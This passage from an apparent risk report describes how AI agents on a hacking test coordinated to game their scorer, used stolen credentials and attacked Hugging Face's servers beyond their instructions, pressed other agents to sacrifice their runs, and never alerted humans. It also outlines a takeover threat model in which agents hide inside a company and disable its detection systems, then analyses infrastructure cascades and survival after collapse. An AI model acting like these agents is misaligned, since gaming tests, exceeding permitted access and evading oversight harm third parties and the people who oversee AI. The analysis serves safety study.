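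Concentration makes it possible for AI systems worldwide to fail at the same time, but they are much less likely to fail permanently. Because the systems don't reinfect one another, a repaired system stays repaired. A shared fault could keep them all down only if it prevented its own repair, for instance by wrecking the machines it ran on or cutting off the power and communications that engineers need to fix them.

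## Agents that drew one another into an attack in July 2026

The experiments on spread all began with text or code that someone had designed, but the attack on Hugging Face began when an agent stuck on a test asked for help. No outside attacker was involved. OpenAI let three researchers investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, working from the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

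### From a request for help to an attack

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way, which the test's developers had not intended. About 95 per cent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

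Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a place where other agents could see its messages and asked them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had a shortcut that gave the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check how they got the answer, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have earned full marks just by submitting the answer.

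One agent organised much of this work. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so the founder handed over its notes. While this agent was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of them to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

Agents targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find records of similar tests there, which might show how the scorer worked. On the morning of 10 July, one agent posted working login details for the site. Early the next day it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another agent reproduced the result and posted it. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose rapidly from about 20 to over 90 per cent. By the afternoon, about 60 per cent of the board's messages and files concerned the attack,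 which eventually involved about 700 agents.

The 90 per cent refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Some of them may have taken part only briefly.

The attack had largely faded before Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. The remaining agents also had less reason to continue because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. The board was still there after many of its users had stopped running, and a later set of agents found it and took up habits that the first set had developed.

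### Stated reasons and rare refusals

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, between 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

| Reason found in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
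| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Nearly every agent therefore had a reason related to its own test, and only a quarter cited an assignment. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help. The agent that became the attack's main coordinator wrote that old records might contain "novel exploration" and that it had budget to spare.

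Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions, but this rarely stopped them. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen login details. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent complied, so agents could use messages to restrain one another as well as to recruit.

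A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered warning a human, and none in which an agent tried. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead.

### Contagion, or the same choice made hundreds of times

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, compare the incident to the spread of a disease. They argue that the agents passed the behaviour to one another through messages rather than each producing it independently. They prove that two agents that are each safe alone can be dangerous together, but they offer no new data on the incident.

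The proof uses two kinds of simple agent. Agent A₁ only sends the number 1, and A₂ only sends the number 2. Agent B₁ runs a dangerous program if it receives a 1 and otherwise does nothing, and B₂ responds in the same way to a 2. Each of the four is harmless alone. A₁ is also safe with B₂, and A₂ with B₁, but A₁ with B₁ is dangerous. No list of approved agents can capture this, because a list that allowed both safe pairs would include all four agents and therefore also allow the dangerous pair.

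Franco and Gershenson liken the agents in the July attack to B₁, which does nothing dangerous until the right message arrives. The comparison is imperfect because many of the real agents found the board while already looking for ways to cheat. The proof shows that messages can turn safe agents into dangerous ones, but it can't show that this happened in July.

The other explanation is that the agents behaved alike because they were similar. Nearly all ran on one model and had the same kind of task, and many of those tasks were impossible in the same way. Once they knew that Hugging Face was open to attack, each might have made the same choice even if no other agent had joined the attack. This would be a common-mode failure caused by a shared disposition, and the board would only have triggered it.

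Several of Wijk and colleagues' findings support this explanation, though they don't argue for it. On 6 July, before the test began, OpenAI replaced the service that earlier agents had used for messages, which erased everything on it. New agents built a new board within two days. They built at least two, because the founder of the main board didn't know that others had started one about five hours earlier. Agents also created personal mailboxes twice, about five hours apart, apparently without the second copying the first. Agents could understand messages too terse for an outsider to follow easily, possibly because the sender and reader were instances of the same or a similar model working on similar tasks.

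Models from more than one company have behaved this way. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

Agents on the board clearly copied some behaviour from one another. One agent looked at another's mailbox about seven minutes after it appeared, noted the convention and made a mailbox of its own. On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, an agent began signing its messages cryptographically to prove that it had sent them. Within about two and a half hours, 19 agents had published keys for doing the same. These habits were harmless in themselves.

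The most plausible account combines the two explanations. The tendency to cheat and to seek out other agents seems to have come from the model and the task, since it reappeared after OpenAI erased the messages. The choice of Hugging Face spread through the board. Only about a fifth of the agents there were working on it before the breakthrough. One agent cited both causes when it wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

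By this account, the incident was at least partly a self-propagating failure, because agents that joined the attack posted results and assignments that drew in others. The account also suggests that cutting off communication between the agents would have stopped this attack but not removed the tendency behind it.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The main gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group. The investigation covered only agents that had used the board, a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. If agents that never saw the board attacked Hugging Face at a similar rate, the messages can't have mattered much. If almost none did, the board was necessary, though perhaps only as a source of information.

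The timing of each agent's decision could help to separate information from influence. Suppose an agent knows about the attack but hasn't joined. Its chance of joining in the next hour can be written as

λ = a + b × s,

where s is the share of agents already taking part, a is the pull of the information alone, and b is the added pull of the other agents. If b is zero, joining is fastest just after the news arrives and slows as fewer agents remain to join. If a is close to zero, joining starts slowly and is fastest when about half have joined.

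The busiest hour came more than three hours after the breakthrough, which looks more like the second pattern. But agents read the board at different times, and the news took time to appear there in a usable form. More participants also produced more information, so even a detailed record of who read what might not be enough to separate a from b.

An experiment could distinguish a shared disposition from contagion. Researchers would give one group of isolated agents the facts in a neutral document, with no sign that other agents were involved, and give a second group the same facts along with messages from participants. Similar rates of joining in both groups would favour a shared disposition, while a much higher rate in the second would favour contagion. The researchers could then repeat the test with solvable tasks and with other models. Outsiders can't run it on the most important model,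 the research model, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it and restricted access to it.

Going by the published figures, the research model's agents may have joined the attack more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's search for agents that had used the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol. If Sol accounted for 5 per cent of the 700 attackers, about 35 of its 122 agents joined, or 29 per cent, against 62 per cent for the research model. These rates are rough, and the Sol agents may have had smaller budgets or started at different times. A real difference would show that the model matters, but it would fit either explanation, because some hosts are also easier to infect than others.

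### Agents that harmed other agents

The agents on the board also damaged one another's chances of completing their tasks. Some experiments risked ruining the test run of whichever agent ran them, so the organisers looked for volunteers with little budget left. One volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer's task was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds". The volunteer appears to have gone ahead.

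Several volunteers crashed or disabled their own runs. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes, the most in any five-minute interval for 16 hours, and another agent told the rest to halt the experiment they seem to have been running. After an earlier volunteer went silent, others posted warnings against repeating its test. Both dangerous practices and warnings against them could therefore spread through the board.

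Those agents were cooperating, but agents with conflicting tasks might have reason to disable one another. Such agents may soon meet more often. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents will soon interact more, in institutions that still assume oversight at human speed is enough. Anthropic acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about what this will look like at scale.

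AI agents in conflict could disable one another, but anyone with the weights and a working computer can run a disabled agent's model again. To end AI systems permanently, a conflict would have to destroy every copy of the weights or the means of running them, and nothing on the message board came close to that.

### A warning about takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, considers the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last before it is too late. Writing in a personal capacity, she said it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover when compared with publicly known cases from six months earlier, in which single agents altered tests or opened answer files.

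She worries that a future group of agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disable the systems meant to detect it. The group could then draw in more capable models as the company built them. If the company and later governments handed more and more of their work to AI, the group might eventually seize military power. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up the hidden operation within about six months of the report. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but she believes they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer.

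Cotra's "more than halfway" is a personal judgement with no defined scale. The July agents also depended on computers that OpenAI controlled, and their attack faded once many of the runs had ended. Agents would have to survive such a shutdown to take over, so her warning is more relevant to loss of control than to joint extinction.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They found no sign that it had lied but couldn't rule that out. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained output that agents had falsified, apparently in small tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators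 say that, apart from the omissions they note, it withheld nothing important to their conclusions.

The conditions were unusual too. For the test, OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking, which Wijk and colleagues think would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Almost all the agents were also the same model, and many were stuck on impossible tasks, so they were more alike than the agents in most networks are likely to be.

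The incident is the best evidence so far that harmful behaviour can spread among hundreds of agents without anyone planning it. The agents caused a serious security breach while trying to get a better test score, and the investigators describe no attempt to hurt people. The agreed scope of the investigation did not include whether such agents would do something much more harmful in other circumstances.

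## How failing AI systems could bring down infrastructure

None of the AI faults described so far has cut off anyone's electricity or water. To do that, a fault would have to affect the machines or people that run those services. The damage could then spread further than the fault, because each infrastructure service depends on several others.

### How one service depends on another

Power stations need fuel, and many need water for cooling. Water companies need electricity to run their pumps. The lorries that bring food to shops need fuel, and both shops and filling stations need electricity and a working payment system. LibreTexts' *Infrastructure Interdependencies* describes how a power failure can disrupt water supply, then farming and eventually banking.

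Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) set out a widely used framework for dependencies between infrastructure systems in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, and Petit and Lewis (2016) explain its four types in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*. A physical dependency involves resources or equipment, such as fuel for a power station. A cyber dependency involves data, and a geographic one exists when a single flood or earthquake could hit two facilities. Logical dependencies cover the rest, mostly human decisions, such as a company's response to higher prices. An AI fault would probably enter through a cyber dependency, but its effects could then spread through any of the four types. If drivers heard that fuel deliveries had failed and rushed to fill their tanks, the shortage would spread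 through a logical dependency.

Rinaldi and his co-authors cite the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite, which knocked out more than 80 per cent of digital pagers in the United States and left many hospitals unable to page their doctors.

Power and communications depend on each other especially closely. Grid operators monitor and control distant equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems. *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017) explains that these systems receive their commands over a communication network, whose routers and phone masts need power from the grid. A failure in either network can therefore spread to the other and then back to the first.

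One failure can also worsen another that it didn't cause. If the phone network is down when a storm damages a power line, organising a repair crew takes longer. Engineers call this an escalating failure, and it matters most during recovery.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at the Australian research agency CSIRO reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI and critical infrastructure. In many of the uses they describe, the AI sorts alerts, summarises incidents or suggests which weakness to fix first, and a person decides what to do. Other systems change settings, open switches or place trades on their own. Simpler automation, much of it unrelated to language models, has done such things for decades.

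An AI system that only gives advice can still cause harm. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid company whose AI assistant draws on a document that an attacker has altered. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation. The operator is short of time and the advice looks consistent with normal procedure, so they follow it and strain neighbouring parts of the grid. People tend to trust automated advice too much, a well-known problem that predates modern AI. Human oversight is therefore a safeguard only if the operator has the time and information to disagree.

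There is less evidence about AI systems that act. Of the 226 sources, 157 covered new abilities for attackers and defenders, 40 covered who keeps control, and only 23 covered failures that spread between systems. These are counts of publications, not incidents. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on spread sparse, so public evidence is not enough to determine how a modern AI model would behave in charge of a grid. Older automation does show how quickly a cascade can develop once machines respond to one another.

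### A model of sudden collapse

The best-known theory of such cascades comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), published in *Nature* in 2010. It models two networks, A and B, with equal numbers of nodes. A might be a set of power stations and B the computers that control them. Links within each network are random, with an average of k per node. Every node in A has one partner in B, and neither can work without the other. A node must also belong to the largest connected cluster in its own network to work.

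1. A random share of the nodes in A fails, leaving a share p.
2. The partners of the failed nodes stop working in B.
3. The losses break A into pieces. Every node outside the largest piece fails, and so does its partner in B.
4. The new losses break B into pieces. Every node outside the largest piece fails, and so does its partner in A.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until nothing more fails.

Let P be the share of all nodes still working at the end. In a single network with no partner, a node works if it survived the initial failure and has at least one link to the main cluster. By the same reasoning as for the final size of an outbreak,

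P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

Here kp takes the place of the reproduction number, so the main cluster survives only if kp is above 1, which means p must be above 1/k.

When two networks depend on each other, a node needs a link to the main cluster in both, so the last factor appears twice:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

Writing x for kP turns this into kp = x / (1 − e^(−x))². The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554, at x = 1.2564. If p falls below 2.4554/k, the only solution is P = 0, so both networks have failed completely. With four links per node, the threshold is 0.61, so losing about 39 per cent of the nodes is enough to bring down both networks. A single network of the same kind could lose up to 75 per cent before failing completely.

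The collapse is also abrupt. At the threshold, x is 1.2564, so P drops straight from 1.2564/k to zero. The table gives solutions of the two equations for k = 4.

| Nodes lost at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

A 2010 review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, also called *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, describes simulations just below the threshold in which the damage nearly levelled off for many rounds before the remaining cluster suddenly vanished. An apparent pause may therefore be poor evidence that a cascade is over.

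Some networks have hubs, a few nodes with very many links. Hubs are known to help a single network survive random failures, because most failures miss them. In the model, however, hubs make two dependent networks more vulnerable to random failures, because a hub can depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does.

Havlin and colleagues illustrate the model with Italy's national blackout of September 2003. They run it on a map of the Italian grid, with each control computer assigned to the nearest power station. In the run, the failure of one station shuts down four computers, which cuts off three more, and the cascade eventually spreads over more than half the system. The simulation uses a real map but doesn't reconstruct what happened during the blackout.

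### Why real grids may be less fragile, or more

The model assumes that every node needs a partner. Havlin and colleagues also describe a version in which some nodes can work alone, like a computer with an emergency generator. The collapse was still abrupt when 80 per cent of the nodes in each network depended on the other network, but when only 10 per cent did, the networks declined gradually, much as a single network does. Enough backup power can therefore prevent a sudden collapse of both networks.

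Another objection is that failure passes between neighbours in the model, but in a real grid, electricity from a failed line takes other routes, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) simulated these flows in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, using a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. They linked it to a communication network through which a control centre could see overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines failed. They then removed 5 per cent of the nodes at random.

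Korkali and colleagues tried three versions of the link between a power grid and its communication network. More links made the grid more robust when the communication equipment had reliable batteries, and also when the equipment could fail where the grid had cut off customers. Buldyrev and colleagues' model implies the opposite. More links did harm only in the third version, where losing a communication node immediately shut down the generators and customers at the same place. They regard that version as unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid it.

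Their results weren't all reassuring, because without any communication network the simulated grid was much more vulnerable than a simple model of contagion had suggested. In *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) also found that power and communication networks can bring each other down. As a remedy, they proposed a control method that redistributes power so that the communication equipment still connected to the grid keeps running and no line overloads.

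Links between two power grids can lower or raise the risk of large cascading failures. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) modelled networks in which each overloaded node passes its load to its neighbours. Adding some links between two networks cut the chance of a very large cascade in either one by up to 70 per cent, because each could absorb some of the other's excess load. Adding too many raised the risk again. The links also increased the total load in the system, which made larger cascades possible across both networks together.

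In Korkali and colleagues' simulations, the control centre always acts to relieve the overload. If a faulty AI system ran the centre, the centre's communication links could carry harmful commands to every part of the grid. The simulations are therefore good evidence about equipment failures, but much weaker evidence about a faulty controller.

### Accidents that nobody can plan for

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. In his account, these systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. They are also tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex.

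Perrow thought complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures, and an organisation can't fully have both.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley challenged Perrow's theory by studying air traffic control, aircraft carriers and electricity grids, which had far fewer disasters than it seemed to predict. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of letting the most knowledgeable person take charge in an emergency. La Porte described the grid as "a system that works in practice, not in theory" (quoted in von Meier's 2019 course *Power Systems for Economists*). Other critics objected that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough to test the theory, and that ordinary negligence explains most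 accidents better. But Scott Sagan studied close calls with American nuclear weapons and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted them better than the Berkeley group's.

The organisations the Berkeley group studied relied on experienced people who had time to notice trouble. Replacing those people with fast automated systems would weaken the best argument against Perrow.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is an example of tight coupling between machines. According to a joint report by two American financial regulators, an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and so made the fund's program sell faster. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones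 index of American shares was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9 per cent.

An automatic rule at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. The feedback came from interactions between trading programs, none of which had malfunctioned in the usual sense, and the five-second pause was enough to stop it.

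A market can stop for five seconds without hurting anyone, and its officials can cancel trades afterwards. Grid operators can't pause or undo the supply of electricity in this way, because generators have to match demand continuously.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's worst blackout for more than twenty years. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, describes the sequence of events. The panel found no single cause, and none of the causes it describes involved an AI system.

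The problem was excessive voltage. Equipment can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. That morning, operators had calmed unusual oscillations in the grid with measures that left the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise their voltage. Many solar and wind plants couldn't adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less of it than the rules required. Spain also allowed voltages close to the level at which generators disconnect to protect themselves.

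| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

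Each generator that disconnected to protect itself stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more generators disconnected. Iberia's grid separated from its neighbours 24 seconds after the first of these losses.

Two defences failed. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, but staff had to switch them on manually. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic systems in both countries also disconnected customers, which is the normal response when generation is lost. Disconnecting them couldn't stop a failure caused by high voltage, partly because their equipment had been absorbing reactive power too.

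Outside Iberia, the cascade briefly disrupted a small area of south-west France but caused no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Disconnecting the lines at the border cut Iberia off from help, but it also kept the collapse from spreading.

Digital Substation puts the total loss in the Iberian blackout at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Recovery began within hours. Power Peak Digest reports that engineers in Spain had eight separate areas running by 15:30, although some early attempts had failed and some lines kept disconnecting. The Portuguese grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning and the Spanish one at 04:00. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that people considered the recovery a masterstroke for an outage of that size.

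The blackout supports both sides of the argument. A modern grid serving two countries collapsed without an attack, faster than anyone could respond. But the grid was back within 16 hours, because almost none of the equipment needed replacing and the people who knew how to restart the grid were at work.

### What could keep the power off

Power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls, so most can't restart when the grid is dead. The restart, called a black start, has to begin with the few that can, such as hydroelectric plants and gas turbines with batteries or diesel engines. Engineers use one of these plants to energise a nearby line, start a second station, and connect customers in small groups so that demand stays close to supply. They then join the separate areas, which must run at the same frequency, and a mistake can shut an area down again.

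Restoring power also depends on communication, because engineers restarting separate areas have to talk to one another and repair crews have to know where to go. Batteries at phone masts and substations typically last for hours, and generators need fuel deliveries. Once backup power runs out, restoration gets harder with each further hour. ENTSO-E's recommendations after the Iberian blackout covered black-start testing and communications.

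People can also lose the skills they would need to run infrastructure when AI fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Operators of an automated plant rarely practise running it by hand, yet they have to take over in the situations the automation can't handle. If AI took over most control-room work for a decade, few of the staff might ever have run a grid without it.

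Damaged equipment would cause the longest delays. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a replacement can take more than a year. If a fault only switched machines off, they would be ready to restart. Running them outside their safe limits could destroy some of them, though many have protective devices that work independently of the control software.

However, operators have restored power manually after a cyberattack. In December 2015, attackers took over control systems at three Ukrainian power companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. Their equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them, but such controls and skills may become less common elsewhere.

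Many operators also keep the networks that run physical equipment separate from office computers and the internet. A worm can't reach the equipment over the network if the separation is complete, but it often isn't. Differences between systems also offer some protection. The American grid alone consists of more than 3,200 independently owned parts, each with its own layout and capacity, according to Brummitt and colleagues. Thapa and colleagues note that attacking such equipment still requires knowledge of the particular site and its physical process, although AI can reduce the effort.

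### What AI adds to the older risks

Cascades, automation and overconfident operators all existed before modern AI, but Thapa and colleagues identify several ways in which AI could make them worse. It could create connections that engineers' maps of physical dependencies don't show, for example if a faulty demand forecast led a grid operator to schedule the wrong generators. It could also shorten the time available to respond, since many physical failures spread over hours while linked software can act in seconds. AI systems meant to protect a grid could also amplify a disturbance by reacting to one another, much as Spain's generators did.

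The use of a shared AI model is the most important added risk factor for a worldwide failure. Separate ownership and varied equipment offer much less protection if thousands of companies use the same AI to run that equipment. The failure in Iberia stopped at an electrical border, but a shared software fault, like the one behind the CrowdStrike outage, could strike grids that aren't connected to each other.

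It is unclear how far AI fits this description today. Thapa and colleagues say that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than methods for checking it are maturing, but they don't estimate how many companies let it control physical equipment. They recommend keeping advisory systems separate from those that can act, limiting what each can do, and preserving a way to run the service without AI. A company that did this could lose its AI and still deliver power or water, though perhaps less efficiently.

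To cause a lasting collapse, a fault would have to cause a blackout and also keep engineers from restoring power. It could damage equipment that takes months to replace, or spread back into the control systems each time engineers restored them. NotPetya's victims could order new computers and call on suppliers that were still working. But if the same fault hit many grids at once, engineers would compete for the same spare transformers and specialists, and fewer grids could draw power from a neighbour.

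## Whether an infrastructure collapse could kill every human

A catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave 820,000 survivors. An infrastructure collapse could cause human extinction only if it also killed the people who grow their own food and draw their own water.

### How few survivors it takes

A minimum viable population is the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to sustain itself over many generations. Luisa Rodriguez estimates it at 100 to 1,000 people, given a reasonable balance of the sexes, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020). Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, says it is a few thousand in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). A catastrophe would have to leave fewer than one survivor for every 8.2 million people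 to push humanity below 1,000.

Falling below the minimum raises the risk of inherited disease but doesn't make extinction certain. Rodriguez cites research that traces today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews to a population of about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their descendants have higher rates of several genetic illnesses, yet their numbers grew rapidly.

Survivors also have to be near one another. If 99.99 per cent of people died, spread evenly, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor. Rodriguez concluded from a rough calculation that 800,000 survivors would either remain in large enough groups or be able to find each other by crossing an area about the size of England or Wales. She is more confident of this if the survivors still have long-distance transport or communication.

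An infrastructure collapse would, however, be deadliest in cities, where people depend on pumps and deliveries, and least deadly in villages that feed themselves. The survivors would therefore tend to live close together and already know how to farm. Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and she expects at least a tenth of them to manage without outside supplies. Even if half of all farmers had already died, at least 50 million people would remain. She adds that if only 1 per cent of the 3.7 million Americans who call themselves "preppers" survived, those 37,000 people alone would be well above the minimum.

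### Farming without industry

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how much food the world could grow if electricity failed everywhere and industry stopped. They list a globally coordinated cyberattack among the possible causes, along with solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere and an extreme pandemic. They studied wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which together provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat.

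Their model compares yields from farmland around the world, in grid cells about nine kilometres across at the equator. It has the form

ln(yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is a growing condition or an input, such as nitrogen, irrigation, pesticide or machinery, and each β measures its effect. Because the equation uses the logarithm of yield, removing an input cuts the yield by a fixed percentage whatever the other inputs are. Taking away machinery, for example, cuts soybean yields by 36 per cent.

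Moersdorf and colleagues then changed the inputs to match a collapse. In the first year, farmers have enough diesel for their machines but only about 12 per cent of the usual nitrogen fertiliser, and electric irrigation pumps don't work. After that, fuel, fertiliser and pesticide have run out, and farmers rely on cattle for ploughing and manure.

| Crop | Loss of yield in the first year | Loss once stocks run out |
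|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The losses are smallest in Africa, at about 26 per cent across the two periods, because many farmers there already use few industrial inputs. In North America and Oceania they reach almost 48 per cent once stocks run out, and could reach 75 per cent in some places.

These estimates may well be too optimistic. Moersdorf and colleagues had no suitable worldwide data on improved crop varieties, and they say this probably makes the losses look too small. They also assume that some transport keeps running and that farmers have the draft animals they need. Comparing farms with and without tractors can't fully capture the effects of suddenly losing them, because a farm that has always worked without a tractor has suitable tools, animals and skills, while one that has just lost its tractor may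 have none of these. The model also predicts, implausibly, that rice yields would rise by more than 10 per cent without pesticides, so it doesn't always separate cause from coincidence.

Even so, the remaining half of the harvest could feed billions of people if it reached them, especially if they ate the corn and soybeans that now go to livestock. Distribution may be the harder problem. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modelled five kinds of infrastructure in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, using Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as a case study. They found that a cyberattack on the American grid could seriously disrupt food supplies but that fair distribution might prevent famine. Widespread famine became possible after an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, when recovery took a year.

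Both studies support the claim that a long, worldwide loss of power could kill an enormous number of people, but neither describes a world in which nobody can grow food.

### The case that some people would survive

Rodriguez makes the most detailed argument that collapse would probably not lead directly to extinction. She defines collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, such as power, industrial farming and government, failing at the same time for more than six months. She asks whether each of three catastrophes would lead to extinction within about a generation.

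| People killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

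Her argument relies on a "grace period", in which survivors live on leftover supplies while they learn to produce their own food. These supplies would last billions of people only several months to a year. In her first case, she expects violent competition and starvation to reduce 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million, for whom the remaining goods might last a decade or more. By then, many could have learned to farm, fish or hunt. Estimates of how many people the Earth could support range from about 10 million as hunter-gatherers to as many as 3 billion as subsistence farmers.

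History provides some evidence that people might not survive without modern infrastructure. In the nineteenth century, more than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the local Inuit lived well, because the explorers didn't know how to hunt there. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a collapse would have libraries, matches, knives and neighbours who knew how to farm. She checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved such explorers, and found almost all of it or close substitutes.

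Long blackouts could also lead to radioactive contamination. Some of the world's roughly 440 civilian nuclear reactors need backup generators to keep cooling water moving when the grid is down, and a reactor could melt down if its generators failed. Rodriguez doesn't know how likely this is, but she argues that contamination would leave large areas habitable. The Chernobyl accident contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, most of it below lethal levels. Australia covers almost 3 million square miles and has one reactor.

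A collapse caused by AI would differ from all three of her cases because it might begin with everyone alive. Stores would then empty sooner, and the early famine and fighting could be worse. But every subsistence farmer would also be alive at the start, with fields and tools intact.

### Survival in separate groups

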